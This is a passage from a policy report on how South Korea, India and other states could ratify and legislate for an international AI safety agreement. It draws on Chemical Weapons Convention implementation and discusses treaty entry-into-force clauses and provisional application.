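| D: revision of the annex | A threshold in a presidential decree | A link between the decree and the annex |
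| E: penalties | Fines of up to 30 million won | Much higher fines, and offences for serious breaches |

The main problem for Duty A is timing. The act's threshold counts computation that a developer has already used, so a company may cross it only near the end of a training run. As under Japan's planned rules, a laboratory that offered its model to nobody might have no duties. The Assembly would need to require notice based on a developer's plans and to cover developers that provide no service.

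Because the agreement would rank as a statute, a defence official could argue under Duty C that it overrides the military secrecy statutes, as the later and more specific law, and allows inspectors to see classified material. Few officials would risk prosecution by relying on that argument, so the Assembly should amend the secrecy laws expressly. It should also penalise companies that refuse entry, because Article 43 does not directly punish them for obstructing an investigation.

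Duty D is the easiest to implement because the government can change a presidential decree without an Assembly vote. Article 75 of the constitution requires a statute to define specifically what it delegates, so the amended act should identify the annex and state how far the government may follow it. As in the EU, notification would also need a threshold separate from the one for the safety duties.

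The government could submit the amending bill together with its request for consent. The Assembly passed 14 implementing bills on the day it approved the trade agreement with the United States. A bill for the example agreement would be harder to draft quickly, because the science ministry favours what it calls "minimum regulation". The ministry would have to propose heavier penalties than any it has been willing to enforce so far.

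## Approving and implementing an AI agreement in India

India's government can join a treaty without asking Parliament and, unlike British ministers, does not have to wait 21 days first. In 2016 it ratified the Paris climate agreement 24 days after the Foreign Ministry denied that it had made any decision. Implementation can take much longer, because a treaty gives officials no power over companies until Parliament passes a statute. India has no AI statute, although its IT minister called for one in October 2026.

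### Who makes treaties

The Constitution divides the subjects of legislation into three lists, one for the national Parliament (the Union List), one for the states and one that they share. Entry 14 of the Union List covers entering into treaties and implementing them. Article 73 lets the national government act on any subject on which Parliament can legislate.

Parliament could therefore regulate how the government makes treaties. It had never done so, as the National Commission to Review the Working of the Constitution noted in its consultation paper *Treaty-Making Power Under Our Constitution* (2001). Without such a law, the government negotiates, signs and ratifies treaties on its own authority. Before the Cabinet decides, the ministries concerned give their views, and the lead ministry asks the law ministry whether India needs new legislation.

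Article 253 lets Parliament make any law for the whole country to implement a treaty, even on a subject that normally belongs to the states. The commission presumed that the drafters wanted to avoid the limit on Canada's federal parliament, which could not implement treaties on provincial subjects. The Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, had ruled this in 1937. For an AI agreement, Article 253 would be most useful for inspections, because inspectors might need police help and policing is a state subject.

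The article also covers decisions made at international conferences. Parliament relied on a 1972 UN conference in Stockholm when it passed the Environment (Protection) Act in 1986. A summit declaration on AI might therefore be enough to support a national law, even without a treaty.

### The Paris Agreement

India signed the Paris Agreement on 22 April 2016, and the Cabinet approved ratification for 2 October, Gandhi's birthday, according to *Cabinet approves ratification of the Paris Agreement* (2016) on the Prime Minister's website, PMINDIA. The decision came suddenly. On 8 September a Foreign Ministry spokesman said domestic processes were still under way, contradicting an American account of a meeting between Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Obama. Modi announced the ratification at a party meeting later that month, three days before the Cabinet approved it. Deccan Herald reported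 at the time that the government did not explain the change.

The Cabinet also attached a declaration that India was ratifying in the context of its national laws, its development agenda and its access to affordable clean energy, among other things, according to Zee Business' *Govt approves ratification of the Paris Agreement on Gandhi Jayanti*. If India made a similar declaration about an AI agreement, it might later argue that its existing laws limited what inspectors could see.

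The Paris Agreement was unusually easy to ratify. Each country sets its own climate target, so India did not need a new law first. The Cabinet could ratify the example agreement just as quickly, but India would then owe other countries notifications and inspections that its officials had no power to enforce.

### When a treaty needs a statute

The leading case arose from a border dispute in the Rann of Kutch, a salt marsh between India and Pakistan. An arbitration tribunal awarded part of it to Pakistan, and several Indians went to court, arguing that the government could not give up territory without amending the Constitution. In *Maganbhai Ishwarbhai Patel Etc. vs Union Of India*, Chief Justice Hidayatullah (1969) held for the majority that the award only settled where an uncertain boundary ran, so the government could carry it out without an amendment.

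Justice Shah agreed with the result but wrote in a separate opinion that the government needs legislation if carrying out a treaty would restrict the rights of citizens or others, or change the law. Otherwise it can act alone. Under this test, India could pass on incident reports it already had, as part of Duty B, without a statute. It would need a statute to make developers report their training runs (Duty A), admit inspectors to private data centres (Duty C) or punish companies (Duty E).

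The Supreme Court applied a similar rule strictly in a 2023 case involving the food company Nestlé. India's tax treaties with Switzerland, France and the Netherlands promised a lower tax rate if India later offered one to another member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. India agreed lower rates with countries that later joined the OECD, and Nestlé and other companies claimed the same rates. But under Indian tax law, treaties take effect through a notice in the official gazette, and the government had not issued one for the lower rates.

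The Supreme Court of India (2023) ruled against the companies. According to EY's *India's Supreme Court rules 'notification' mandatory to invoke Most Favored Nations clause*, the court held that a treaty clause that changes existing law has no effect until the government notifies it under the tax statute, even if India has already agreed to the clause in a treaty that is in force. The law firm AZB & Partners (2023) called the judgment retrograde and warned that it could disrupt expectations. In response, Switzerland withdrew the corresponding benefit from Indian companies starting in January 2025.

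India can also ratify a treaty and then fail to pass the statute needed to implement it. In November 1993, a forty-member parliamentary committee opposed the main terms of a draft world trade agreement on patents. The government signed practically the same text in 1994 without going back to the committee or to Parliament, according to the National Commission to Review the Working of the Constitution. The government made the first changes to patent law through a temporary ordinance, but the bill to replace it stalled in the upper house and lapsed in 1996.

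India then argued before the World Trade Organization (WTO) that administrative instructions to its patent offices were enough. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this in December 1997, but Parliament did not amend the patent law until March 1999, more than four years after the duty began. An instruction from the IT ministry would be an equally weak way to carry out an AI agreement. In March 2024 the ministry told online platforms to get its permission before offering untested AI models in India. Critics questioned whether it had the legal power to require this, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later.

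### Treaties in cases about rights

Courts have been more willing to use treaties when an individual's constitutional rights are at stake. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that a UN human rights treaty could not override Indian law, though judges should interpret unclear laws in line with the treaty. The court went further in *Vishaka* in 1997. India had no statute on sexual harassment at work, so the judges used the UN convention on discrimination against women to interpret the constitutional right to equality. They issued rules that bound employers until Parliament legislated in 2013.

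In another case, the court approved compensation for unlawful arrest even though India had made a reservation to the treaty clause requiring such compensation. The judges relied on the court's earlier decisions about constitutional rights, so the reservation no longer mattered.

A person whom police misidentified using an AI system might use this approach to rely on an AI agreement's safeguards in a privacy or equality claim. The approach would help a regulator much less. Article 20 of the Constitution bars courts from convicting anyone except under a law in force at the time of the offence, so judges could not create criminal penalties for an unreported training run.

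### The argument over a parliamentary vote

Members of Parliament tried to change the procedure during the world trade negotiations of the 1990s. In 1992, M. A. Baby gave notice of a bill that would have required both houses to approve every foreign agreement, including memoranda and loans. The upper house did not debate it until March 1997. George Fernandes's 1993 bill would also have required approval by state legislatures, but the lower house never considered it.

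Pranab Mukherjee, who later became India's president, gave the fullest reply to Baby. He argued that Parliament could already question the government and had to pass any law a trade agreement required. He said Parliament lacked the time to examine every treaty, since it passed even large budgets without discussion. He also doubted that Parliament would have approved India's treaty with Bangladesh on sharing the water of the Ganges, and recalled that the US Senate had rejected the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War.

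A separate objection concerned the states' powers. In 1994 petitioners asked the Bombay High Court to stop the government from joining the trade agreements without the consent of Parliament and the state legislatures, because the agreements affected agriculture and irrigation, which are state subjects. The court refused, reasoning that because Parliament could legislate on these subjects to implement a treaty, the government could also make the treaty. The commission disagreed, because under Article 73 the national government's executive power generally does not cover state subjects unless Parliament extends it by law.

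States can still block an agreement politically. In 2011 West Bengal's chief minister opposed a deal with Bangladesh on the Teesta river, and the national government did not sign it. A state with large data centres might similarly resist an AI inspection agreement, although it would have no legal veto.

In response to Mukherjee, the commission proposed sorting treaties before Parliament spent time on them. A committee of 10 to 15 members from all parties would have four weeks to decide whether a treaty needed full consideration. The government could conclude simple bilateral agreements on its own, but Parliament would have to approve more important ones before ratification and take part in negotiating major trade treaties. The commission also proposed amending the Constitution so that nobody could claim a right based only on a treaty, which might have discouraged rulings like *Vishaka*.

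These were proposals for public comment. In April 2001 a minister told the lower house that the commission had not yet made any recommendation, according to the Lok Sabha's *National Commission to Review Working of the Constitution* (2001). A later commission on relations with the states recommended a treaty law in 2010, but Parliament has not passed one.

Mukherjee's point about time is a good argument against a vote on every treaty, but not against a vote on one that lets foreign inspectors into laboratories, because Parliament would have to pass a statute for those inspections anyway. If the government asked for Parliament's approval before ratifying, it would at least learn whether the statute was likely to pass.

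### The example agreement under current rules

In December 2025 the government told the upper house of parliament that India did not yet need a single AI law, because existing statutes and sector regulators could handle many of the risks, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The government's voluntary AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025, set out seven principles and make recommendations in six areas.

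| Duty | What Indian rules offer | What an act would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| A: notice before training | Customer records at data centres and cloud companies | A duty to notify above a set threshold |
| B: incident reports within 72 hours | Reports of cyber incidents within six hours | A wider definition of an incident, and permission to send reports abroad |
| C: international inspections | Demands for information about cyber incidents | A right of entry for Indian and foreign inspectors |
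| D: revision of the annex | No equivalent | A power to adopt new thresholds by notification |
| E: penalties | Penalties under cyber security and data protection law | Fines and offences for the new duties |

The Information Technology Act of 2000 is the most useful existing law. Under the act, the government's cyber security agency, CERT-In, issued directions in April 2022 that require companies to report cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them. These include attacks on AI systems. But like the Chinese and British rules, the directions probably do not cover a model that misbehaves without harming a network. Companies that disobey CERT-In can be fined, and individuals can be imprisoned for up to a year.

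The same directions could help with Duty A. They require data centres and cloud companies to keep, for at least five years, their customers' names and reasons for renting the service. A regulator could use these records to look for training runs that nobody had notified, but they do not show how much computation a customer used or planned to use. The government also rents subsidised processors to Indian developers, and could make notification a condition of those contracts without waiting for Parliament. This condition would not affect developers that used their own hardware.

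The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has much larger penalties, up to 2.5 billion rupees for failing to secure personal data. The rules issued in November 2025 gave companies 18 months to prepare for most of the Act's duties. Companies will have to send details of a breach to the Data Protection Board within 72 hours, the same period as in Duty B, but only if the breach involves personal data.

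In February 2026 the government tightened the rules for online platforms, requiring labels on AI-generated content and faster removal of unlawful material. These rules apply after someone has produced the content, so they would do little to carry out any of the five duties.

For Duty D, Parliament could set the first threshold and let the government adopt the committee's later figures by gazette notification. The Nestlé judgment makes the notification essential. If the committee halved the threshold and the government did not publish the new figure, the change would bind India internationally, but developers could probably keep following the old threshold. The act should therefore set a deadline for publication.

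Inspecting state laboratories under Duty C might not require a change to India's Official Secrets Act of 1923, because officials can disclose secrets to people they are authorized to inform. The obstacle would be political, since India would probably want the same arrangement it has for international nuclear inspections, which cover the civilian reactors it has listed but not its military sites.

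### Who would enforce an AI act

No existing body could enforce the whole agreement. CERT-In could receive incident reports, since it already works around the clock and deals with foreign counterparts. India's AI Safety Institute could assess models and advise on thresholds, but it is a research network with no power to give orders. The new act would have to create a regulator or give one of these bodies powers of entry and enforcement, as India's Chemical Weapons Convention Act of 2000 did for chemicals. A regulator inside the IT ministry would be quicker to set up, but the ministry also promotes India's AI industry and might be reluctant to fine it.

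The government may already be planning a suitable law. On 8 October 2026 IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI safety, deepfakes and skills within a month. He wanted a "techno-legal solution" and said that industry would be mainly responsible for tackling the risks, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later he said that the risks had crossed a threshold that called for legislation (Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026)). This reversed the government's position of December 2025, but he did not say which duties the law would impose.

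The consultation paper had not appeared by 6 December. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

The government can move very fast once it has a bill. In August 2025, Parliament took two days to pass a law banning online money games. Data protection took much longer. The statute came six years after the Supreme Court's 2017 ruling on the right to privacy, and the rules followed two years later. An AI act would probably take longer than the gaming ban, because the government would first have to settle technical thresholds and choose a regulator.

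### The Framework Convention and the WAICO Agreement

India has not signed the Framework Convention. If the parties invited it to join, the Cabinet could accept without a vote in Parliament. India would still have to show how it met the convention's requirement for independent oversight. Voluntary guidelines and a ministry-run institute would not satisfy that requirement.

India has also stayed out of WAICO, the China-led organisation, according to The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026). The opinion piece suggests that security concerns and India's other alliances may explain this, and warns that India could lose influence over AI rules. Brazil and Russia, its partners in the BRICS group of emerging economies, both signed the agreement to establish WAICO, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

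Nine days before the signing in Shanghai, India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told a UN meeting in Geneva that the global dialogue on AI governance must take place at the UN (IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026)). India might therefore find a UN treaty easier to accept than one negotiated elsewhere. In October, according to EconoTimes, Vaishnaw urged the countries with the strongest AI industries to agree on shared principles for evaluating AI, but he did not propose a treaty.

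## Inspections, company reports and penalties under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors visit chemical plants, many of them privately owned. China, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India and all 27 EU member states are parties. They have therefore already made one industry report its plans and admit foreign inspectors, as the example agreement would require of AI developers. An AI law could reuse much of the wording, but a computer model is far harder to inspect than a chemical plant.

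### What the Convention requires at home

Industry needs many poisonous chemicals, so governments could not ban them all. Manufacturers now use phosgene, a poison gas in the First World War, to make plastics. Article VI therefore requires each party to ensure that people make and use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. An annex sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, while companies often make Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities, according to the UK Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

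Article VII requires each party to make it a crime for anyone on its territory to do what the Convention forbids states to do, and to apply that law to its citizens abroad. Each party must also name a national authority to deal with the treaty's international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

Every year governments declare to the OPCW what their chemical plants did in the previous year and what they plan for the next, and companies supply much of this information. The plans are due at least 90 days before the year begins for Schedule 1 chemicals and at least 60 days before for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. If a plant later adds to its Schedule 2 or 3 plans, the government must declare the addition at least five days before the work starts. Plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of ordinary organic chemicals are also covered, because some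 could switch to making weapons.

OPCW inspectors visit some of the declared sites to check the declarations, and sometimes take samples. A party that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in that party's territory, declared or not. The inspectors can arrive in the country with as little as 12 hours' notice. No party appears to have ever requested one of these inspections. The host government can protect secrets during such a visit by removing papers, covering equipment and logging off computers, which the Convention calls "managed access". The OPCW and its members must keep what they learn about companies confidential.

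### The national laws

| State | Implementing law | Ratification | Who is in charge | Maximum penalty for weapons offences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Act of April 1995 | September 1995 | Economy, trade and industry ministry | Life in prison |
| China | State Council regulations of December 1995 | April 1997 | Industry ministry | Death, under the Criminal Law |
| United Kingdom | Act of April 1996 | May 1996 | Department for Energy Security and Net Zero | Life in prison |
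| South Korea | Act of August 1996 | April 1997 | Trade and industry ministry | Life in prison |
| India | Act of August 2000 | September 1996 | National authority in the Cabinet Secretariat | Life in prison |

In all five states, companies need official permission to make Schedule 1 chemicals and must report on their work with chemicals from the other schedules. Officials of the host state escort OPCW inspectors.

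Japan's Diet passed its law within weeks of the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The law lets inspectors chosen by the international body enter business premises in the presence of Japanese officials, examine records and take samples. A company that refuses commits an offence. Japan therefore has a precedent for letting foreign AI inspectors accompany its own. South Korea's act has a similar inspection system, and in 2006 the National Assembly extended the act to biological weapons rather than writing a separate one.

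China relied on regulations and ministry rules. Under the 1995 regulations, a company that hides data or obstructs officials faces a fine of at most 50,000 yuan (about $7,000). In December 2001, the Standing Committee amended the Criminal Law to add heavy penalties for illegally making, trading, transporting or storing toxic substances. It was responding to the September 11 attacks, not to a complaint from the OPCW. China has since accepted several hundred inspections at chemical plants and at sites where the Japanese army abandoned weapons in the Second World War.

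That record weakens the argument that China would need a statute before it could admit AI inspectors. But the 1995 regulations predate the Legislation Law, which since 2000 has allowed only statutes to govern matters of state sovereignty. Chinese officials also might not want to rely on the old approach for a more sensitive industry.

India ratified the Convention almost four years before Parliament passed the act, and the act took effect only in July 2005. In the meantime India had a national authority created by government resolution. The resolution, reproduced by Indian Kanoon, said that officials would have to collect data continuously from "industrial units scattered all over the country". India was still able to declare a stockpile of chemical weapons in 1997 and begin destroying it under international supervision, because the government could open its own sites without a statute.

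### How the British act works

The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* lets the UK government send any person a notice requiring them to supply information it needs for the Convention, and to keep records so that the information will be available. People who ignore a notice can be fined, and those who knowingly give false information face up to two years in prison. Ministers can also order everyone who fits a certain description to identify themselves, so that the government can reach companies it doesn't know about.

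Under Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, the minister authorises treaty inspections, and no judge's warrant is required. The authorisation names the inspectors and describes the area they may visit. If the British escort asks for help, the police may use reasonable force. The occupier can demand to see a copy of the authorisation, but nobody can challenge it in court until the inspection is over. Obstructing the inspectors is an offence punishable by a fine. For an ordinary criminal investigation, by contrast, officials need a warrant from a justice of the peace before they can search premises by force.

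British drafters had already used almost the same entry clause in the *Arms Control and Disarmament (Inspections) Act 1991*, which covers inspections of conventional forces. They could probably adapt it again for an AI agreement.

The system is fairly small. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero contacts about 350 organisations a year, and 11 held new licences to make, possess or use Schedule 1 chemicals in 2025. The OPCW carried out five inspections in the UK that year, bringing the total since 1997 to 227. Three were at plants making organic chemicals, and inspectors took samples for analysis at one. The other two were at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory. Foreign inspectors therefore already enter a British military site, as they would under Duty C of the example agreement, although at Porton Down they visit only a small Schedule 1 facility and a store for old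 weapons.

### The EU's member states

Only states can join the Convention, so the EU is not a party. Each member state ratified it and passed its own implementing law, some before ratifying and others after. Germany legislated in August 1994, ten days before ratifying. France ratified in March 1995 but did not pass its main implementing law until June 1998. Ireland ratified in 1996 and legislated in 1997. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) lists all 27 member states as having the basic legislation. The EU itself contributes mainly by regulating exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, whereas in the nuclear field Euratom has its own inspectors.

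National laws set different rules on entry. The Irish Statute Book's *Chemical Weapons Act, 1997* (1997) allows officers to use force to enter a site only if a warrant authorises it, whereas in the UK a minister's authorisation is enough. Within the EU, the authorities depend on companies to report trade in listed chemicals between member states. A shipment from Germany to France, for example, is a transfer between two parties to the Convention but crosses no customs border.

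For military laboratories, the EU's 27 member states could each implement an AI agreement through national law, since they would have to act there anyway. For commercial data centres, an EU regulation would be better. Under separate national laws, a developer could rent computers in whichever country gave inspectors the weakest powers, and moving a training run is much easier than moving a chemical plant.

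### How many parties have the required laws

By March 2026, 131 of the 193 parties had reported laws covering all of the OPCW's "initial measures" (OPCW, 2026). Another 36 had laws covering some of them, and 26 had either reported no law or sent no information. The initial measures are the minimum for a party with no chemical plants to declare: definitions, controls on listed chemicals, prohibitions, penalties, jurisdiction over citizens abroad, a power to make regulations and a national authority.

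The number of parties with full coverage has grown slowly. It was 107 in 2013, sixteen years after the Convention entered into force. Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues (2025), from two non-profit groups that work on arms control law, noted in *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that it had risen by only two in the year to July 2025. They want parties to go beyond the minimum, for example by overseeing research that could have both peaceful and military uses.

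The OPCW collects these figures by questionnaire. In March 2025 it asked every party for an update, and 136 replied, including only nine of the 27 that then had no reported legislation. For parties that did not reply, it generally kept the status from earlier reports. Some governments reported less legislation than they had the year before, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping. The OPCW checks some answers, and 159 parties have sent it the text of at least some of their laws.

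Even accurate answers would leave a lot out. A party can be among the 131 without any law that lets inspectors into a chemical plant, because access is not one of the initial measures. The United States and Russia both have full coverage, but the 1998 US implementing statute lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the UK holds Russia responsible for the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, which Russia denies. The figures count only laws, so they don't show how often governments prosecute anyone or how many companies fail to report.

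### The most common gaps

Governments find it easier to ban chemical weapons than to build the administrative system to support the ban. Every party except Somalia has a national authority. In July 2025, 153 parties had fully prohibited chemical weapons in their own law and 150 had penalties for violations. But only 132 fully applied their criminal law to citizens abroad, and 118 had full rules on access for inspectors, though countries without declarable plants may not need such rules.

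More than half the African parties lack full legislative coverage, while every party in Eastern Europe has it. Iceland has only partial legislation, so wealth doesn't fully explain the differences. The OPCW attributes the delays to other priorities, changes of government, staff turnover, poor coordination between ministries and a lack of people who can draft the law. None of these reasons involves opposition to the Convention, so a government could sincerely support an AI agreement and still go decades without passing a law to implement it.

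Practical help seems to get national laws passed in some cases. In July 2025 a delegation from the Marshall Islands, including three members of parliament, visited the OPCW to learn about the Convention and how to pass a law implementing it. Their parliament adopted the law that September. The OPCW also publishes a checklist of the clauses a national law needs, with the provisions of the Convention that require them. An AI agreement could include a model law from the start.

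Keeping laws up to date is a separate problem. In November 2019 the parties added new chemicals to Schedule 1, including the type of nerve agent used in Salisbury. The changes bound every party from 7 June 2020, 180 days after formal notice. Five years later, the OPCW knew of only 82 parties whose domestic law included the changes or needed no amendment. Another 12 were working on updating their laws, and the other 99 had either not acted or not reported.

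How a change to the list takes effect in each country depends largely on how its law refers to the list. Some countries copied the list into a statute, others copied it into regulations or a national control list, and some refer to the Convention's own annex. The British act refers to the annex and prints the list only "for ease of reference". Revisions of the training threshold under Duty D would raise the same problem, probably far more often, since the 2019 decisions were the first changes to the chemical schedules since the Convention entered into force.

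### What an AI law could copy

The Convention's declarations of planned activity are a good model for Duty A, notice before training. A developer could send its government a yearly list of planned training runs and then report any additions a few days before they start. The later notices would probably provide most of the useful information, because a laboratory's plans can change completely within a year.

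The British power to make unknown companies come forward would be useful where AI developers rent computers and own no recognisable site. The duty to keep records would be even more valuable for AI than for chemicals. A chemical process can leave traces for a sampling team to find, but if a developer deletes the logs of a training run, inspectors may have little left to examine except electricity bills and the cloud company's invoices.

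For Duty C, inspections, the entry clause would need little change for an AI law. It provides for named inspectors, an official escort and police help, and bars court challenges until the visit is over. However, it authorises entry to a described area, while a single training run can use several data centres and have its records on servers in another country. An AI law should therefore also cover remote accounts and require the developer to produce logs wherever it keeps them.

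Two other British clauses would be dangerous to copy. The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* makes inspectors' samples and approved equipment inviolable, so the authorities cannot search them. This protects sealed chemical samples from tampering, but under an AI agreement it would also stop the authorities from searching a hard drive onto which an inspector had copied a model's weights. The agreement should instead keep storage devices on site, or let both sides check what leaves the building.

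Inspectors also have much the same immunity from prosecution as diplomats. A law that threatened them with prison for leaking secrets would achieve little unless the international body waived that immunity. Negotiators could require the body to waive it whenever there was credible evidence of theft.

Managed access would also need to change for an AI agreement. When a host logs off its computers during a chemical inspection, inspectors lose little, because most of the evidence is in tanks and pipes. In a data centre, inspectors would need to examine the computers, so the host would need a way to show how much computation a run had used without revealing the model.

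Duty E, penalties, could follow the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, with fines for companies that fail to report and prison for people who knowingly mislead the authorities. The act also makes directors and managers personally liable if a company commits an offence with their consent or through their neglect. Personal liability may deter a rich AI company better than a modest fine would. A duty to apply the law to citizens abroad would also help to cover training runs on computers in another country.

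The heaviest penalties would not carry over to an AI agreement. States impose life sentences for making chemical weapons because the weapons have no lawful purpose. Training a large model is normally legal, and the offence under Duty A would be failing to disclose it. Courts and voters would probably accept fines based on a company's turnover much more readily than life sentences.

### How far the comparison holds

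Researchers on AI verification have taken the Convention seriously as a precedent. In 2024 Akash Wasil and colleagues compared agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on export controls to find lessons for AI. They stressed reliable verification, rules that can adapt to new technology, and a balance between openness and security. In a 2023 study of nuclear arms control, Mauricio Baker argued that with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty could be about as difficult as the nuclear inspections that states have already managed.

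AI inspectors would also have fewer firms to cover. Only a handful of companies train the largest models, whereas British officials contact 350 organisations about chemicals. Inspectors could visit every company several times a year instead of choosing a sample. But each firm would matter more to its government, which might defend it harder than one chemical plant among dozens. It would also be difficult to publish statistics without revealing secrets. If a country with one large developer announced that it had received one notice, competitors would know whose it was.

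The most serious objection to the comparison is that AI models can be copied. Someone who steals the plans of a chemical plant still has to build it and find the ingredients, but someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only computers to run it. AI companies therefore have more reason than chemical manufacturers to fear inspectors, and a government that wanted to cheat could move a model to another site before inspectors arrived.

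Physical evidence can also disappear before inspectors arrive, even when a government is cooperating. In January 2026, OPCW staff went to a site near Aleppo in Syria to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have been chemical weapons. According to the OPCW, officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were, then said that someone had removed them in December, about a month before the visit, and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Syria's new government has been cooperating with the organisation and opened an investigation.

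Yonadav Shavit proposed one answer to the copying problem in a 2023 paper on monitoring large training runs. Software on AI chips would occasionally save a record of the model in memory, and developers would keep enough information to prove how they had trained it. Inspectors could then examine a sample of chips and check the saved records against the developers' information. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly collect enough chips for a large run. The approach monitors hardware because it is harder to copy than a model. It depended on technical methods that still needed work when Shavit wrote, and on the cooperation of chipmakers, which the Convention's declarations never required.

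Thresholds are another weak point. The 200-tonne limit for organic chemicals has lasted since the 1990s because a factory's output is a fairly stable guide to its size. A limit on computing power goes out of date much faster, so governments that have often been slow to carry out even one change would have to carry out changes regularly.

Baker's study recommended starting with an incomplete system whose legal powers and precedents would let governments close the gaps quickly once they had the political will. National laws on company reports and inspectors' entry to sites could be part of such a system. They would let inspectors begin with records, site visits and interviews while engineers worked on better ways to check the chips.

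## Scheduling approval so that the agreement enters into force in time

International inspectors have no right to visit a state until the agreement binds it. Governments that want inspections by a fixed date therefore have to work out the latest safe date for signing. They start with the target date and subtract the waiting period in the entry-into-force clause, then the time each state needs to approve the agreement and pass implementing laws. The clause can matter more than the speed of any parliament, because it determines which states the others have to wait for.

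### Entry-into-force clauses

The simplest entry-into-force clause requires a set number of ratifications. The UN treaty on marine life in the high seas needed 60. It passed that number in September 2025, when Morocco and Sierra Leone joined, and was due to take effect the following January, according to AZERTAC's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold* (2025). The UN's new cybercrime convention will enter into force 90 days after the 40th ratification, AZERTAC reports. No single state can block such a treaty from taking effect. But an AI agreement with the same kind of clause could be brought into force by forty countries that have no large data centres, which would leave inspectors with almost nothing to inspect.

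Other clauses specify which parties must ratify as well as how many. The Framework Convention, for example, requires three of its five ratifications to come from Council of Europe members. Its Article 30 lists the EU separately from the member states among those that may sign, so the EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

Four more signatories must ratify the convention before it can enter into force, and at least three of them must be Council of Europe members. Fifteen members have signed in their own name, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Each ratification counts equally, whatever the country's size, so the convention would enter into force without the UK, Japan or the United States if Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay ratified it.

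The convention would enter into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the last necessary ratification. If that ratification came on 30 September 2027, the convention would enter into force on 1 January 2028, but a delay of one day would move the date to 1 February.

An entry-into-force clause can also require approval by parties that account for a minimum share of a global total, as the Paris Agreement did with greenhouse gas emissions. An AI agreement could require approval by parties that together hold, say, 70% of the world's AI computing power. Governments would first have to agree on how much each country has, and some treat that as secret.

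### The nuclear test ban treaty

Some entry-into-force clauses name the states that must ratify. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 states that had nuclear power or research reactors when governments negotiated it. The treaty will enter into force 180 days after the last of them ratifies, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. It is still not in force, although 187 states had signed it by September 2025, according to CTBTO's *14th Article XIV Conference calls for renewed action for CTBT entry* (2025), and Tonga became the 179th party in July 2026.

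Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. China signed the treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it, and neither have the United States, Egypt, Iran and Israel. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), so the treaty is further from entering into force than it was a few years ago.

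During the 1996 negotiations, India objected to the entry-into-force clause as unprecedented and contrary to customary international law, according to UNODA's *History of the Treaty*. It also wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date. India's refusal prevented a consensus at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it with the clause unchanged. The treaty therefore could not enter into force without ratification by India, which had already rejected it.

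The treaty has still had some effect. The head of the test ban organisation told the UN that states have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The organisation has existed in preparatory form since November 1996 and runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations. However, it cannot carry out on-site inspections, the part most like Duty C of the example agreement, until the treaty enters into force.

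Negotiators of an AI agreement will be tempted to make its entry into force depend on ratification by particular states, since no government wants inspectors in its laboratories while a rival's laboratories stay closed. They could reduce the risk that one of these states blocks the agreement by naming only a few and letting the states that have ratified bring it into force among themselves after three years. The 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America similarly let each state waive the conditions for entry into force, so the treaty could start to apply among the states that waived them before the others had ratified.

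### Provisional application

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. According to the *Draft guidelines and draft annex constituting the Guide to Provisional Application* (2021), by the UN's International Law Commission, provisional application creates a binding duty unless the states agree otherwise, and a state that breaks this duty is responsible for the breach.

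However, a state can end it just by giving notice, and the guide sets no minimum notice period. A government could therefore stop applying Duty C on the day inspectors announced a visit. The treaty can set a minimum notice period, which should be several months for inspections.

Domestic law is a harder limit on provisional application. The guide applies the usual rule that a state cannot use its own law to excuse a failure to perform. If the UK agreed to apply Duty A from the day it signed, it would be in breach the first time a developer ignored the duty, because no British statute would require the developer to give notice. States can avoid this by agreeing to apply the treaty only as far as their existing laws allow. The EU would then have substantial obligations to the others from the start, while India would have very few. The Commission adds that provisional application is not "a means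 of bypassing domestic procedures".

Some parts of the example agreement need no new law, so governments could apply them before it enters into force. Governments could exchange incident reports they already hold, open civilian state laboratories and let the committee start work on the annex. Syria went further in 2013, when it declared that it would apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally. The Convention has no clause on provisional application, but no party objected, and inspectors arrived about two weeks before the Convention entered into force for Syria. Under the guide, the other parties would now have to accept such a declaration expressly.

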